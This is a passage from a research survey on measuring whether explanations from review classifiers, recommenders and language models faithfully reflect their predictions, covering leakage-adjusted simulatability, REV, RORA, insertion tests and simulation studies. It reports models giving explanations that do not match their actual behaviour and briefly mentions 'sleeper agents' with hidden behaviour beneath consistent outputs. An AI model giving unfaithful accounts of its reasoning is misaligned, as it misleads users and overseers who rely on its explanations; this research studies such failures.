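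The headphones text has the right polarity but the wrong reason, like Xie and colleagues' "great cookies" example. A check for factual consistency would help here, since the review never mentions sound. Such errors are common in recommenders, which have to predict what a user will say about an item. In *Sur la Cohérence Factuelle des Modèles de Recommendation Explicables*, Kabongo and Guigue tested six of them on five categories of Amazon reviews. The explanations scored 0.81 to 0.90 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, but their factual precision, as judged with a language model, was only 4.4% to 32.9%. But a wrong detail in a recommendation isn't always unfaithful. The system may have output a 5 because it wrongly predicted that the user would care about sound.

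The kettle example is different because its text and label both take the sarcasm literally, so both are wrong. The text is a fairly faithful account of the mistake, but its agreement with the label doesn't show that the label is correct. A shopper who sees praise next to a 5 has no hint that the kettle leaks. The accuracy term that Pan and Wei add to their score would penalize this pair, but it requires the gold label.

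### Adjusting for leakage

Hase and colleagues designed a measure for texts like "great product". It is based on *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. Their observer, or *simulator*, is a pretrained language model, T5, that they train on the outputs of the model under study. An explanation's raw gain is the simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone.

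The raw gain also rewards an explanation for stating the answer. Hase and colleagues therefore have the simulator predict the output from the explanation alone, and they treat the explanation as leaking if this prediction is right. *Leakage-adjusted simulatability*, or LAS, is the average of the gains in the two groups:

LAS = ½ · (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations).

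Each group counts equally, whatever its size. Suppose a model labels 1,000 reviews and explains each label, and 900 of the explanations leak:

| Explanations | Number | Right from the review alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 720 | 810 | +10 points |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 860 | +8 points |

The raw gain is 8 points, but LAS is (10 − 10) / 2 = 0. The explanations add 10 points when they give the label away and subtract 10 when they don't. The loss barely shows in the raw gain because leaking explanations are nine times as common.

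For review summaries, the leakage indicator is almost the same as label agreement. Both record whether a reader arrives at the predicted label from the text alone. The main difference is that the simulator has trained on the model's own texts and labels, so it could also learn a private code like those that can develop between selectors and predictors trained together. The agreement test counts a match as a success, whereas Hase and colleagues hold this factor constant before judging an explanation's quality.

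They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Their results show that a simulator can predict most of a model's answers even when the model's explanations have a low LAS. On the commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of one label-first model's answers when given its explanations, compared with 90.1% when given human-written ones. But the model's LAS was −1.3, while the human explanations scored 14.7. On the sentence task, a parallel model had an LAS of −15.8 despite a 93.7% success rate, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator.

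Human ratings don't correct for leakage either. Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they supported the answer. The simulator's prediction from the explanation alone was a better guide to these ratings than either of its other two predictions. Leaking explanations averaged 3.21 on the sentence task, and the others averaged 3.02. The difference is small, but it means that asking people whether a text supports a label partly measures whether the text reveals the label.

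LAS reduces the credit for restating a label but doesn't remove it. Suppose 900 texts contain only the label, such as "five stars", and raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while 100 blank texts leave it unchanged. LAS is then (20 + 0) / 2 = 10, although no text contains a reason. LAS is also undefined if every text leaks the label, because the non-leaking group is empty.

The scores also depend on chance and on the simulator. With three random seeds, the label-first model scored −1.3, 0.3 and 6.3 on the commonsense questions. Replacing T5 with another language model, RoBERTa, as the simulator changed the score of human explanations on the sentence task from 4.3 to −1.1. The first three authors also acted as the simulator for 600 examples. They could guess the label from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classified as non-leaking.

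### Counting only new information

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each rationale with a *vacuous* one, which merely combines the input and the label in a sentence. A real rationale has to add something to that. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

They train two evaluators to predict the label y. One, g′, receives only the vacuous rationale b, while the other, g, also receives the rationale r. The score for one example is

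REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.6 and g gives it 0.9, REV is 0.41 with natural logarithms. If r only repeats b, both probabilities should be about 0.6 and the score about zero. If r points to a different label and the probability under g falls to 0.3, the score is −0.69. Averaged over a test set, REV estimates *conditional V-information*, which is how much r reduces uncertainty about the label for a given family of models (V) that already have b.

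On commonsense questions, REV rated vacuous rationales low, as intended, while LAS and the accuracy-based score of Wiegreffe and colleagues both rated them highly. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as crowdworkers did on 230 examples.

REV doesn't penalize an explanation for supporting a wrong label. Chen and colleagues applied it to step-by-step reasoning from two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and had an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered 59% correctly and averaged 0.99. For each model, the scores were distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. That is reasonable for a measure of support, but users can't tell from a high score whether to believe the answer.

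Star ratings pose a more basic problem. In the mushroom sentence, the evaluator still has to infer "refrigerator", but a vacuous rationale for the bowls, such as "These bowls deserve 3 stars", would state the label outright. If g′ already gives that label a probability of 0.99 from this rationale, even a perfect explanation can score only 0.01.

### Unlearning the words that leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, raise this objection to REV and propose a measure that tries to ignore leaking words. It has three stages:

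1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. Words that strongly affect its predictions count as leaks, since such a model can hardly follow an argument and has to rely on shortcuts.
2. A text generator rewrites those words once for each possible label, leaving the rest of the rationale alone. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the recorded label stays the same.
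3. An evaluator trains on all the versions together, with a penalty unless the same predictor is optimal for every version. The rewritten words point to different labels in different versions, so the evaluator has to rely on something else.

The score is the average of log p(label | input, rationale) − log p(label | input), where the second probability comes from a model that never receives a rationale.

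Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationales list relevant facts, for example that people can ride horses. A good measure should give them about the same score with or without "The answer is True" at the end, and rank both above texts that only state the answer:

| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Vacuous sentence | Answer only |
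|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. RORA is the only one of the four that gets the order right. REV scores the bare answer highest. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a phrase rather than "True" or "False", REV does rank the facts well above the bare answer, but LAS puts the bare answer first (0.506, compared with 0.365 for the human rationales). RORA also fits human judgments of individual rationales better than REV does, though its correlation is still modest (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV).

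RORA might not work for reviews, because the words in a headline that reveal the rating are often the reasons for it, whereas the word "True" in a yes-or-no question is separate from the facts about horses. A small model trained on headlines would probably flag "great", which is fine, but also "tippy" and "leaks". The generator would then change "tippy" to "sturdy" for the 5-star version, and the evaluator would learn to ignore the bowls' main fault.

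Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that even the form of a sentence can give away the label, since "A is a B" tends to go with one label and "A is not a B" with another. Headlines probably have forms like this too. For example, the "but" in "Bright, but they tip over" suggests a middling rating.

REV and RORA scores measure how well a text supports a label for an outside model trained on gold labels, which is also different from faithfulness. If the headphone customer had mentioned the sound as well, "fantastic sound" would support a 5 even if the classifier had responded only to "comfortable". LAS comes closer to measuring faithfulness because its simulator predicts the model's own output, but the same text would still help the simulator guess 5.

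### Measures from 2026

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that leakage remains a problem when large language models act as simulators. Their simulators receive examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predict its output for new texts that come without explanations. The classifier gets half of these new texts wrong.

On film reviews, the simulators chose the gold label nearly 100% of the time, with or without explanations. They evidently judged each review's sentiment and largely ignored the classifier. On a balanced sample, this strategy predicts the classifier's output correctly only about half the time, and an explanation can't raise the score if the simulator doesn't use it.

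One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1" and needs the examples to learn which is which. With the names hidden, Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only names the predicted class. It beat every other explanation of its type because it revealed what the anonymous labels stood for. They recommend including a baseline like this in every such evaluation. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might use the explanations better.

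Another solution is to tell the observer the answer from the start. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a predictor model receives a question and another model's answer to it, then predicts that model's answer to a similar question, once without and once with the explanation. Restating the original answer earns nothing, since the predictor already has it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

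(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 80% to 85% counts as 25% of the possible improvement, because it gains 5 of the remaining 20 points. Across 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the models' own explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors.

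Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar design for questions about Wikipedia passages. Explanations written after the answer improved predictions of a model's answers by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved them by 18 to 24. Much of the larger gain wasn't specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Reasoning by Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18. The reasoning mostly helped the predictor understand the passage, which any competent model's reasoning could do.

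*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a blunter correction for reasoning traces, removing credit whenever a detector finds the answer in the displayed part of the trace. The detectors are imperfect, with F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.82 on hand-labeled sentences.

### A test on recommenders

Xie and colleagues looked for these problems in systems that generate a review as the explanation for a predicted rating. They compared four models on Amazon film reviews, TripAdvisor and Yelp, generating 10,000 explanations with each model on each dataset. NRT, PETER and PEPLER predict ratings as well as generating text, while Att2Seq only generates text.

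The *text-label agreement error* is the mean squared difference between the recommender's predicted rating and the rating estimated from the generated text by a BERT model trained to estimate ratings from reviews. It was 1.39 for films, 0.84 for TripAdvisor and 1.18 for Yelp.

A separate test examined whether the models' preference for a text depends on its sentiment. Xie and colleagues took customers' reviews with 4 or 5 stars and had another language model rewrite them as negative. They then compared the probabilities that each recommender gave to the original and the rewrite for the same user and item. The table shows how often it preferred the original, where guessing would give 50%:

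| Model | Films | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Att2Seq | 14.6% | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| NRT | 55.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% |
| PETER | 60.3% | 47.3% | 49.4% |
| PEPLER | 70.0% | 63.3% | 21.0% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the explanations generally match the predicted ratings but that the link is brittle. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it looks.

The agreement errors are identical to two decimal places for all three models that predict ratings. This is very hard to believe, because PEPLER's typical rating error on TripAdvisor is 1.71 stars and PETER's is 0.81, so their predicted ratings must differ a good deal, and the texts differ too. Perhaps the calculation used something that doesn't vary between models, such as the customers' own reviews, or someone copied the numbers by mistake. Either way, the agreement errors are not evidence that any particular model's texts match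 its ratings.

Even at face value, the reported errors aren't small. If predicted ratings followed the Sports distribution, a text reader that always guessed the average rating of 4.34 would have a mean squared error of 1.04. The reported error is larger than that on two of the three datasets.

The reversal test ranks customers' reviews, not the explanations the models generate. A recommender might rank "awful service" above a customer's unusually worded praise without ever generating either. The test also doesn't use the predicted rating. If the model predicted 2 stars for a hotel that the customer gave 5, ranking the negative text higher would be consistent with its prediction. Wording also affects the ranking, because a language model gives higher probabilities to common phrases, and automatic rewrites may contain more of them. Att2Seq's 14.6% on films is far below chance, which suggests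 that something other than sentiment affects the results.

The test shows that these models don't reliably favor positive text for items that users liked. To find out whether a model's explanations depend on its predictions, one would reverse the sentiment of an explanation it generated and compare the two versions given its own predicted rating.

Xie and colleagues mixed each customer's review with 100 random reviews edited to mention the same feature of the item, then had the models rank them. All the models did better than chance, but none came close to picking out the right review consistently. A separate classifier labeled only 1.4% to 8.2% of the generated texts as implying what the customer had said. When PETER received a key word from the customer's review, the figure rose to between 24% and 28%. So these systems often miss the customer's reasons, whether or not they get the sentiment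 right.

### In defense of the agreement check

Agreement checks are easy to run. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (2026) uses a few rules to extract a damage level from a model's reasoning and compares it with the level the model predicted, which requires no human readers or further training. The rules look first for a concluding statement of the level, so reasoning that ends with the predicted level will pass almost regardless of what comes before. But the check does catch reasoning that ends with a different level, and the paper presents it only as a diagnostic.

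The check would also catch gross failures in review models, such as the summary "worst toaster i have ever owned" next to a predicted rating of 5 stars. With the figures at the start of this section, a single mismatch halved the probability of faithfulness.

A defender of the check can add that a sentiment label contains very little information. On the Sports distribution, a star rating carries about 1.6 bits, less than the answers to two evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. Thousands of reasons can lead to the same five-star rating, and comparing polarity can't distinguish between them. On this view, it is unfair to criticize the check for missing reasons that no comparison of labels could reveal.

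That is a good defense of the check as a filter, but it doesn't show that an explanation matching the label is faithful. The explanation contains much more information than the label, which may carry only 1.6 bits. For example, "Quick to set up and waterproof" specifies what counted in the tent's favor, and those details can be wrong even when the polarity is right. Identifying the reasons behind the prediction therefore requires another kind of evidence.

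The filter also becomes less useful once developers train for agreement. Suppose a penalty for mismatches raises the share of unfaithful texts that match the predicted label from 85% to 97%, without making any of them faithful. The filter then catches 3% of them instead of 15%.

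## Tests that change the input or the explanation

Researchers can investigate why a model predicted a label by changing the review or the explanation and observing how the model's outputs change. If the explanation is faithful, the label should change when the stated reasons change but not when irrelevant details change.

Suppose two models are given the review "Lovely bright bowls. My complaint is that they tip over." Both output 3 stars and the headline "bright, but they tip over". The *opinion model* outputs 3 because the tipping partly cancels out the bright colors. The *phrase model* outputs 3 for any review that contains the exact words "my complaint is", and 5 for all others. Both write their headlines from the opinions in the review, but the headline is a faithful explanation only for the opinion model. Both still pass a plain agreement check because most readers would give the headline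 about 3 stars.

### Adding noise

Wiegreffe and colleagues add increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. At each noise level, they count how many labels change and measure how much the rationales still help a second model find the correct answer. If the noise degrades the labels but not the rationales, or the reverse, the two can't be strongly linked inside the model.

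Wiegreffe and colleagues tested T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on commonsense questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. With a noise variance of up to 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible rationale. At 20, it produced fragments of the question instead of an answer, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across all the commonsense questions, accuracy fell most between 15 and 20, and the rationales were least helpful at 20. The researchers conclude that the labels and rationales are strongly associated.

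Both bowl models would probably pass this test. The noise affects every word, so "my complaint is" and "tip over" become unreadable at about the same level. The phrase model's label and headline would then break down together, although they depend on different words. Even the outputs of two separately trained networks might break down together. Parcalabescu and Frank also criticize the loose standard for how similar the two responses must be.

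Sia and colleagues point out that a generator can pass the test because its text varies with the label it receives. In a label-first version of the phrase model, noise that blurs the phrase changes the label to 5, and the generator writes "lovely bright bowls". The model passes because the label and text change together, even though the original headline was unfaithful.

### Comparing the words that matter

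Another test by Wiegreffe and colleagues checks whether the label and the rationale depend on the same input words. They use gradients to estimate how strongly each word affects the label, then mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words throughout the dataset. After retraining the model on the masked data, they measure how much worse the rationales become. They also do the reverse, masking the words that matter most to the rationale and measuring the effect on the labels.

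In both directions, this did more damage than masking random words. But two unrelated models could also pass this test, because "bright" and "tip" matter for almost any task involving the bowl review, while "that" and "they" seldom do. Wiegreffe and colleagues say that their tests check only necessary conditions for faithfulness, not sufficient ones.

Parcalabescu and Frank developed a measure, CC-SHAP, that works on a single input and needs no retraining. It uses SHAP to calculate each input word's contribution, positive or negative, to the label and to each word in the explanation. It then scales the contributions so that their absolute values add up to 1, averages the explanation's contributions over its words, and compares the result with the label's contributions by cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the input words contribute in the same proportions to both outputs, and −1 means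 they contribute in opposite ways.

With invented contributions for three parts of the bowl review, the calculation looks like this:

| Output | "bright" | "my complaint is" | "tip over" | Similarity to headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, both models | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | |
| Label, opinion model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Label, phrase model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

CC-SHAP separates the two models here, which the agreement check can't do. But it compares only which words mattered, not the explanation's meaning. The explanation "Bright, and they never tip over" would also depend on "bright" and "tip over", so it could score just as well.

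In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) tried a similar comparison on a model that answers questions about images and explains its answers. Ambsdorf removed inputs such as the question and the predicted label from the explanation generator, so that it had to rely on information from the part of the model that produced the answer. This should make the explanations more faithful. The similarity score rose for the text inputs of one dataset, but not for its images or for either kind of input in a second dataset. Either the changes didn't have the expected effect on faithfulness or the measure didn't detect it.

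### Inserting a word that changes the label

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert words into an input until the model's label changes. They then check whether the new explanation mentions what they inserted. If x is the input, W the inserted words, f the predicted label and e′ the new explanation, then

if f(x with W) ≠ f(x) and e′ mentions nothing in W, e′ is unfaithful.

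In one example, the model classifies how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a man in a black suit. It predicts "neutral", meaning that the description neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, and gives the explanation "Not all men are tall." Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the prediction to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the color.

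For the bowls, a tester could insert "main" to get "My main complaint is that they tip over." This breaks up the phrase "my complaint is", so the phrase model's label rises to 5. Its headline is still "bright, but they tip over", which doesn't mention "main", so the model fails the test. The opinion model still outputs 3.

Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 16 random adjectives and adverbs in each input, and up to 16 insertions proposed by a language model trained for the purpose. They tested four designs, with one network or two and with or without the predicted label as an input to the explanation generator. The table gives the range over the four:

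| Task | Label changed | Insertion not mentioned, of those | Unfaithful, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Commonsense questions | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Which of two sentences makes no sense | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

No design was consistently better than the others, so training one network to produce both the label and the explanation gave no clear advantage over using two.

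The test covers only explanations for labels that have changed, and one failed insertion is enough to count an input as unfaithful, so trying more words tends to raise the rate. The last column therefore doesn't estimate how many of the models' explanations are unfaithful overall. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the same test with 20 insertions per input, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those in the last column.

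An insertion can also shift the model's focus to other words. Suppose the insertion breaks up the phrase and a classifier then outputs 5 because of "lovely". The headline "lovely bowls" would be faithful but fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to be rare, but leave it to future work.

Matching exact words can also fail on headlines, because a headline may paraphrase the inserted word, as when "rarely tip over" becomes "steady". Atanasova and colleagues found no paraphrases in the 800 examples they checked by hand, so exact matching worked well enough for their explanations. A headline may also omit the inserted word because it is very short and has to leave out most of the review. A summary that copied the whole review, by contrast, would always pass, since it would include any inserted word.

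### Turning the explanation into a new input

If an explanation gives sufficient reasons for a prediction, those reasons alone should lead the model to the same label. Atanasova and colleagues test this by constructing a new input from the explanation. One explanation for a "neutral" label was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." They turned it into the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and the model predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. They could construct such inputs for 39% to 45% of the sentence pairs, depending on the design. The prediction changed for about 17% to 24% of these inputs.

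The test is easier to run on reviews because a headline can itself serve as a short review. Given only "bright, but they tip over", the opinion model outputs 3 again and the phrase model outputs 5. This is an agreement check in which the model's own classifier reads the headline. A classifier that shares spurious cues with the model is a poor outside judge, but this test needs to expose those cues. The main risk is that a classifier trained on whole reviews will handle a five-word input badly. Chan and colleagues' training data, for instance, included no reviews that short.

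#### Removing the words that the model cites

Researchers can ask a large language model directly which words mattered. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) studies three forms of *self-explanation*, in which a language model explains its own answer. The model can list the most important word, return the text with that word blanked out, or rewrite the text so that its prediction should change. If the model only lists the word, the testers blank it out. In each case, they give the edited text to the model in a new session and count the explanation as faithful if the label changes.

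The phrase model would fail if it listed "tip", because blanking that word leaves its label at 3. It would pass if it listed "complaint", because blanking that word breaks the phrase and changes the label to 5. A plain agreement check would score both answers the same, since both read as criticism.

Doi and colleagues trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to give better self-explanations. To find good examples, they blanked the words of each training text one at a time and picked the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's own prediction. The table gives the share of faithful explanations on Sentiment140, a collection of positive and negative tweets. The last column is for control models trained on correct sentiment labels instead of explanations.

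| Model | Form | Before training | Trained on explanations | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | list the word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 12.6% |
| 7B | blank it out | 10.2% | 27.1% | 9.9% |
| 7B | rewrite the text | 17.3% | 24.1% | 12.9% |
| 13B | list the word | 14.0% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| 13B | blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% | 8.0% |
| 13B | rewrite the text | 30.3% | 59.5% | 27.0% |

Training on explanations also raised scores in most of the settings that used news topics or sentence pairs. Across all three tasks, it helped in 15 of 18 combinations of model, form and task.

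Most explanations still fail after training, partly because many predictions don't depend on any single word. In "I hate this awful rain", blanking "hate" leaves "awful", so the label is likely to stay negative. Doi and colleagues found the training examples by trying every word, and even those examples changed the label only 30% to 34% of the time. The 13B model's 25.5% for listing words is therefore fairly close to what the method could achieve.

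They also tested how far the improvement generalizes:

- **More words.** When the 13B model could list as many words as it liked, training raised its score from 23.4% to 43.5%. In comparisons between explanations of the same length, only the listing form improved consistently.
- **Other tasks.** Training the 13B model to list words in tweets raised its listing score by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. The two forms that edit the text carried over poorly.
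- **Other forms.** A model trained only to list words in tweets also got better at blanking them out and at rewriting the text.

The trained model listed different kinds of words for different tasks, such as "hate" and "love" for tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign that it hadn't just learned a fixed pattern. But the training examples and the test both rely on blanking words, so some improvement is expected. The model may also have learned which words usually matter for a task, rather than how to report what affected its own prediction.

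### Editing the explanation

If a model can take an explanation as input, a tester can change the explanation instead of the review. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) make a small edit to an explanation so that it supports a different label. They then ask the model the original question again in a new session, with the edited explanation as context. They count the original explanation as faithful if the model's answer changes to the new label.

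For a review of bowls, a test might change the summary from "bright, but they tip over" to "bright, and they never tip over". A language model passes if it outputs 5 instead of 3 when given the review and the changed summary.

A pass shows that the model's prediction follows the edited explanation, but the original explanation may have played no part in the first prediction. A model that first output 3 because of the phrase "my complaint is" could still switch to 5 because of the edited headline. A model could also fail even though its original headline was faithful, if it detects that the edited headline contradicts the review and keeps its 3.

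Dhaini and colleagues compare the edit test with an average of three other scores:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model generates from it;
- whether the prediction changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support another label;
- whether the model recognizes that it lacks information once the key words are gone from the input.

The two measures gave opposite results for about half of the explanations that GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B generated on six benchmarks.

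Some of this may be due to how they set the pass mark. The averaged score has no natural cutoff, so they count the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the edit test passed three quarters, the two measures would disagree on at least half of the explanations, even if both produced the same ranking. If it passed half and the two measures were unrelated, they would disagree on half by chance.

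The main experiment tests whether explanations help when they accompany six solved examples in a prompt. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models, for randomly selected examples:

| Task | Examples only | With the model's own explanations | With explanations by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 79.1% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 81.4% |
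| Evaluating logical expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | 91.6% |
| School mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.5% |

Choosing the self-explanations that scored as most faithful, instead of random ones, raised accuracy by about one point on average with either measure, but the effects on individual models could be much larger. On mathematics, choosing by the edit test raised the larger Llama model's accuracy by 37 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 41.

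So an explanation's usefulness in a prompt is a poor guide to its faithfulness. The examples in this experiment were also questions the model had originally got wrong, and Dhaini and colleagues had it explain the correct answers. These explanations therefore never gave the reasons for the model's own predictions.

### Predicting answers to related inputs

An observer who knows why a model gave one answer should be better at predicting its answers to similar questions. Suppose the observer knows that a model gave the bowl review 3 stars, and must predict its rating for "Lovely bright bowls. My complaint is that I didn't buy two sets." Given the headline "bright, but they tip over", the observer would expect a 5, since the new review doesn't mention tipping. This prediction is right for the opinion model but wrong for the phrase model, which outputs 3 again.

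Mayne and colleagues used this approach in the study described earlier, which measured what share of the possible improvement in prediction is achieved with self-explanations. In absolute terms, the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

Mayne and colleagues object that inserting random words can produce irrelevant or unnatural inputs. If the new input is too different from the original, the observer also has to guess what else the model has learned. They therefore took real records from seven datasets, including ones on medical diagnosis, income and moral dilemmas, and paired records that differed in at most two features. A pair might describe two heart patients who differ only in age. Reviews don't come as tables of features, so a tester would have to find similar reviews or write them.

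The explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas, where they achieved 6.0% of the possible improvement, and most helpful for predicting diabetes, where they achieved 42.8%. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The explanation looked consistent with the answer, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

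Some of the remaining errors occur because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. An observer who knew each model's most likely answer would have achieved 77.8% of the possible improvement for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual figure was about 35% for both models, so random variation explains only a small part of the gap.

An explanation can also help simply because it gives sensible reasons that many models share. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The figures are percentages of the possible improvement:

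| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit was available from another model that was given the question and the answer but no information about how the first model had reached it.

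### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind don't measure faithfulness, because they compare only the outputs for specially designed inputs, not the processes inside the model. A model could give consistent outputs while using different processes for its answers and its explanations. Passing therefore shows only *self-consistency*, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They say the same of CC-SHAP, although they think it comes closer to the model's inner workings because it tracks how the input contributes to each output.

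They also found that the tests give very different results for the same model. They ran existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On sentence pairs, Llama 2-7B passed the insertion test 65% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the prompt contained a suggested answer. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on a test that paraphrases its reasoning and 0% on three others that shorten, replace or corrupt it. Its answers barely change when the text changes, which counts as a pass on the paraphrasing test and a failure on the other three.

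Some of the tests may still measure faithfulness despite these differences. They look for different failures, and some use explanations written before the answer while others use explanations written after it. But the pass rate on any one test clearly doesn't measure a model's faithfulness in general.

One reply is that failures are still informative, because an explanation that really is inconsistent with the model's behavior can't be faithful if faithfulness requires self-consistency. Atanasova and colleagues make only a limited version of this claim, since they call their metric incomplete. The reply holds as long as the failure doesn't come from a fault in the test, such as a missed paraphrase or a shift of focus to another word.

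Another reply is to define faithfulness by behavior. Mayne and colleagues don't answer Parcalabescu and Frank directly, but they start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Doi and colleagues also define faithfulness by observable behavior. On this view, the explanation and the answer don't have to come from the same internal process, as long as the explanation correctly indicates what would change the answer.

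The behavioral definition suits a shopper or a doctor, who mainly needs to know what the model will do. But under this definition, the explanations that Mayne and colleagues borrowed from other models would count as nearly as faithful as a model's own, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the process they were supposed to explain.

The two sides may be closer in practice than they seem. The opinion model and the phrase model work differently inside, so they label some reviews differently. A behavioral test misses the difference only if it never uses such a review. Inserting "very" before "bright", for example, would change neither model's label, so it would not reveal the difference. Parcalabescu and Frank's example of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behavior beneath apparently consistent outputs, raises the same problem of finding the right inputs. The difference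 would be impossible for such tests to detect only if the two models gave the same output for every possible review, and then it would matter mostly to someone who wanted to modify the model.

#### Testing the tests

A more direct way to judge these methods is to apply them to explanations that are unfaithful by design. Sia and colleagues did this with a classifier that decides whether a sentence follows from an image. The explanation generator normally receives the image, the sentence and the predicted label, but they also tried giving it only one of the three. A good measure should score the explanations highest when the generator receives all three.

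They compared leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) and the association test of Wiegreffe and colleagues with their own method, which uses the logic of an explanation to rewrite the sentence. For example, the explanation "The dog is an animal" changes "The dog is barking at the girl" to "The animal is barking at the girl". The classifier should then give the label that this logic implies.

| Generator receives | LAS | Association test | Rewritten sentence |
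|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.126 |
| Sentence only | −0.035 | 0.561 | −0.200 |
| Image only | −0.063 | 0.298 | −0.055 |
| Label only | 0.068 | 0.630 | −0.245 |

LAS scores explanations generated from the label alone highest. The association test ranks the full generator first and the label-only generator second, which fits the objection that text can pass the test by varying with the label. The rewriting method also ranks the full generator first, but ranks the label-only generator last. However, it works only for tasks in which one statement may follow from another.

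Withholding inputs makes explanations worse in many ways, so even this experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness. Sia and colleagues also note that the full generator's explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful. A cleaner experiment would plant a known cue, like the punctuation marks in the beer reviews described earlier, and compare an explanation that reports the cue with a plausible one that doesn't. Sun also proposes a framework for checking how reliable faithfulness metrics are for the step-by-step reasoning of language models.

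### Applying the tests to summaries and labels

Most of these tests can be used on a model that produces a summary and a sentiment label in parallel, because they require only new outputs for changed reviews. The edit test is the main exception:

| Test | What a tester needs | Possible for parallel outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | access to the numbers that represent the words | yes |
| Influential words | gradients, or output probabilities for partly masked reviews | yes |
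| Inserted word | new labels and headlines for changed reviews | yes |
| Headline as a review | a classifier that can handle very short texts | yes |
| Blanked words | a way to match the headline to words in the review | yes |
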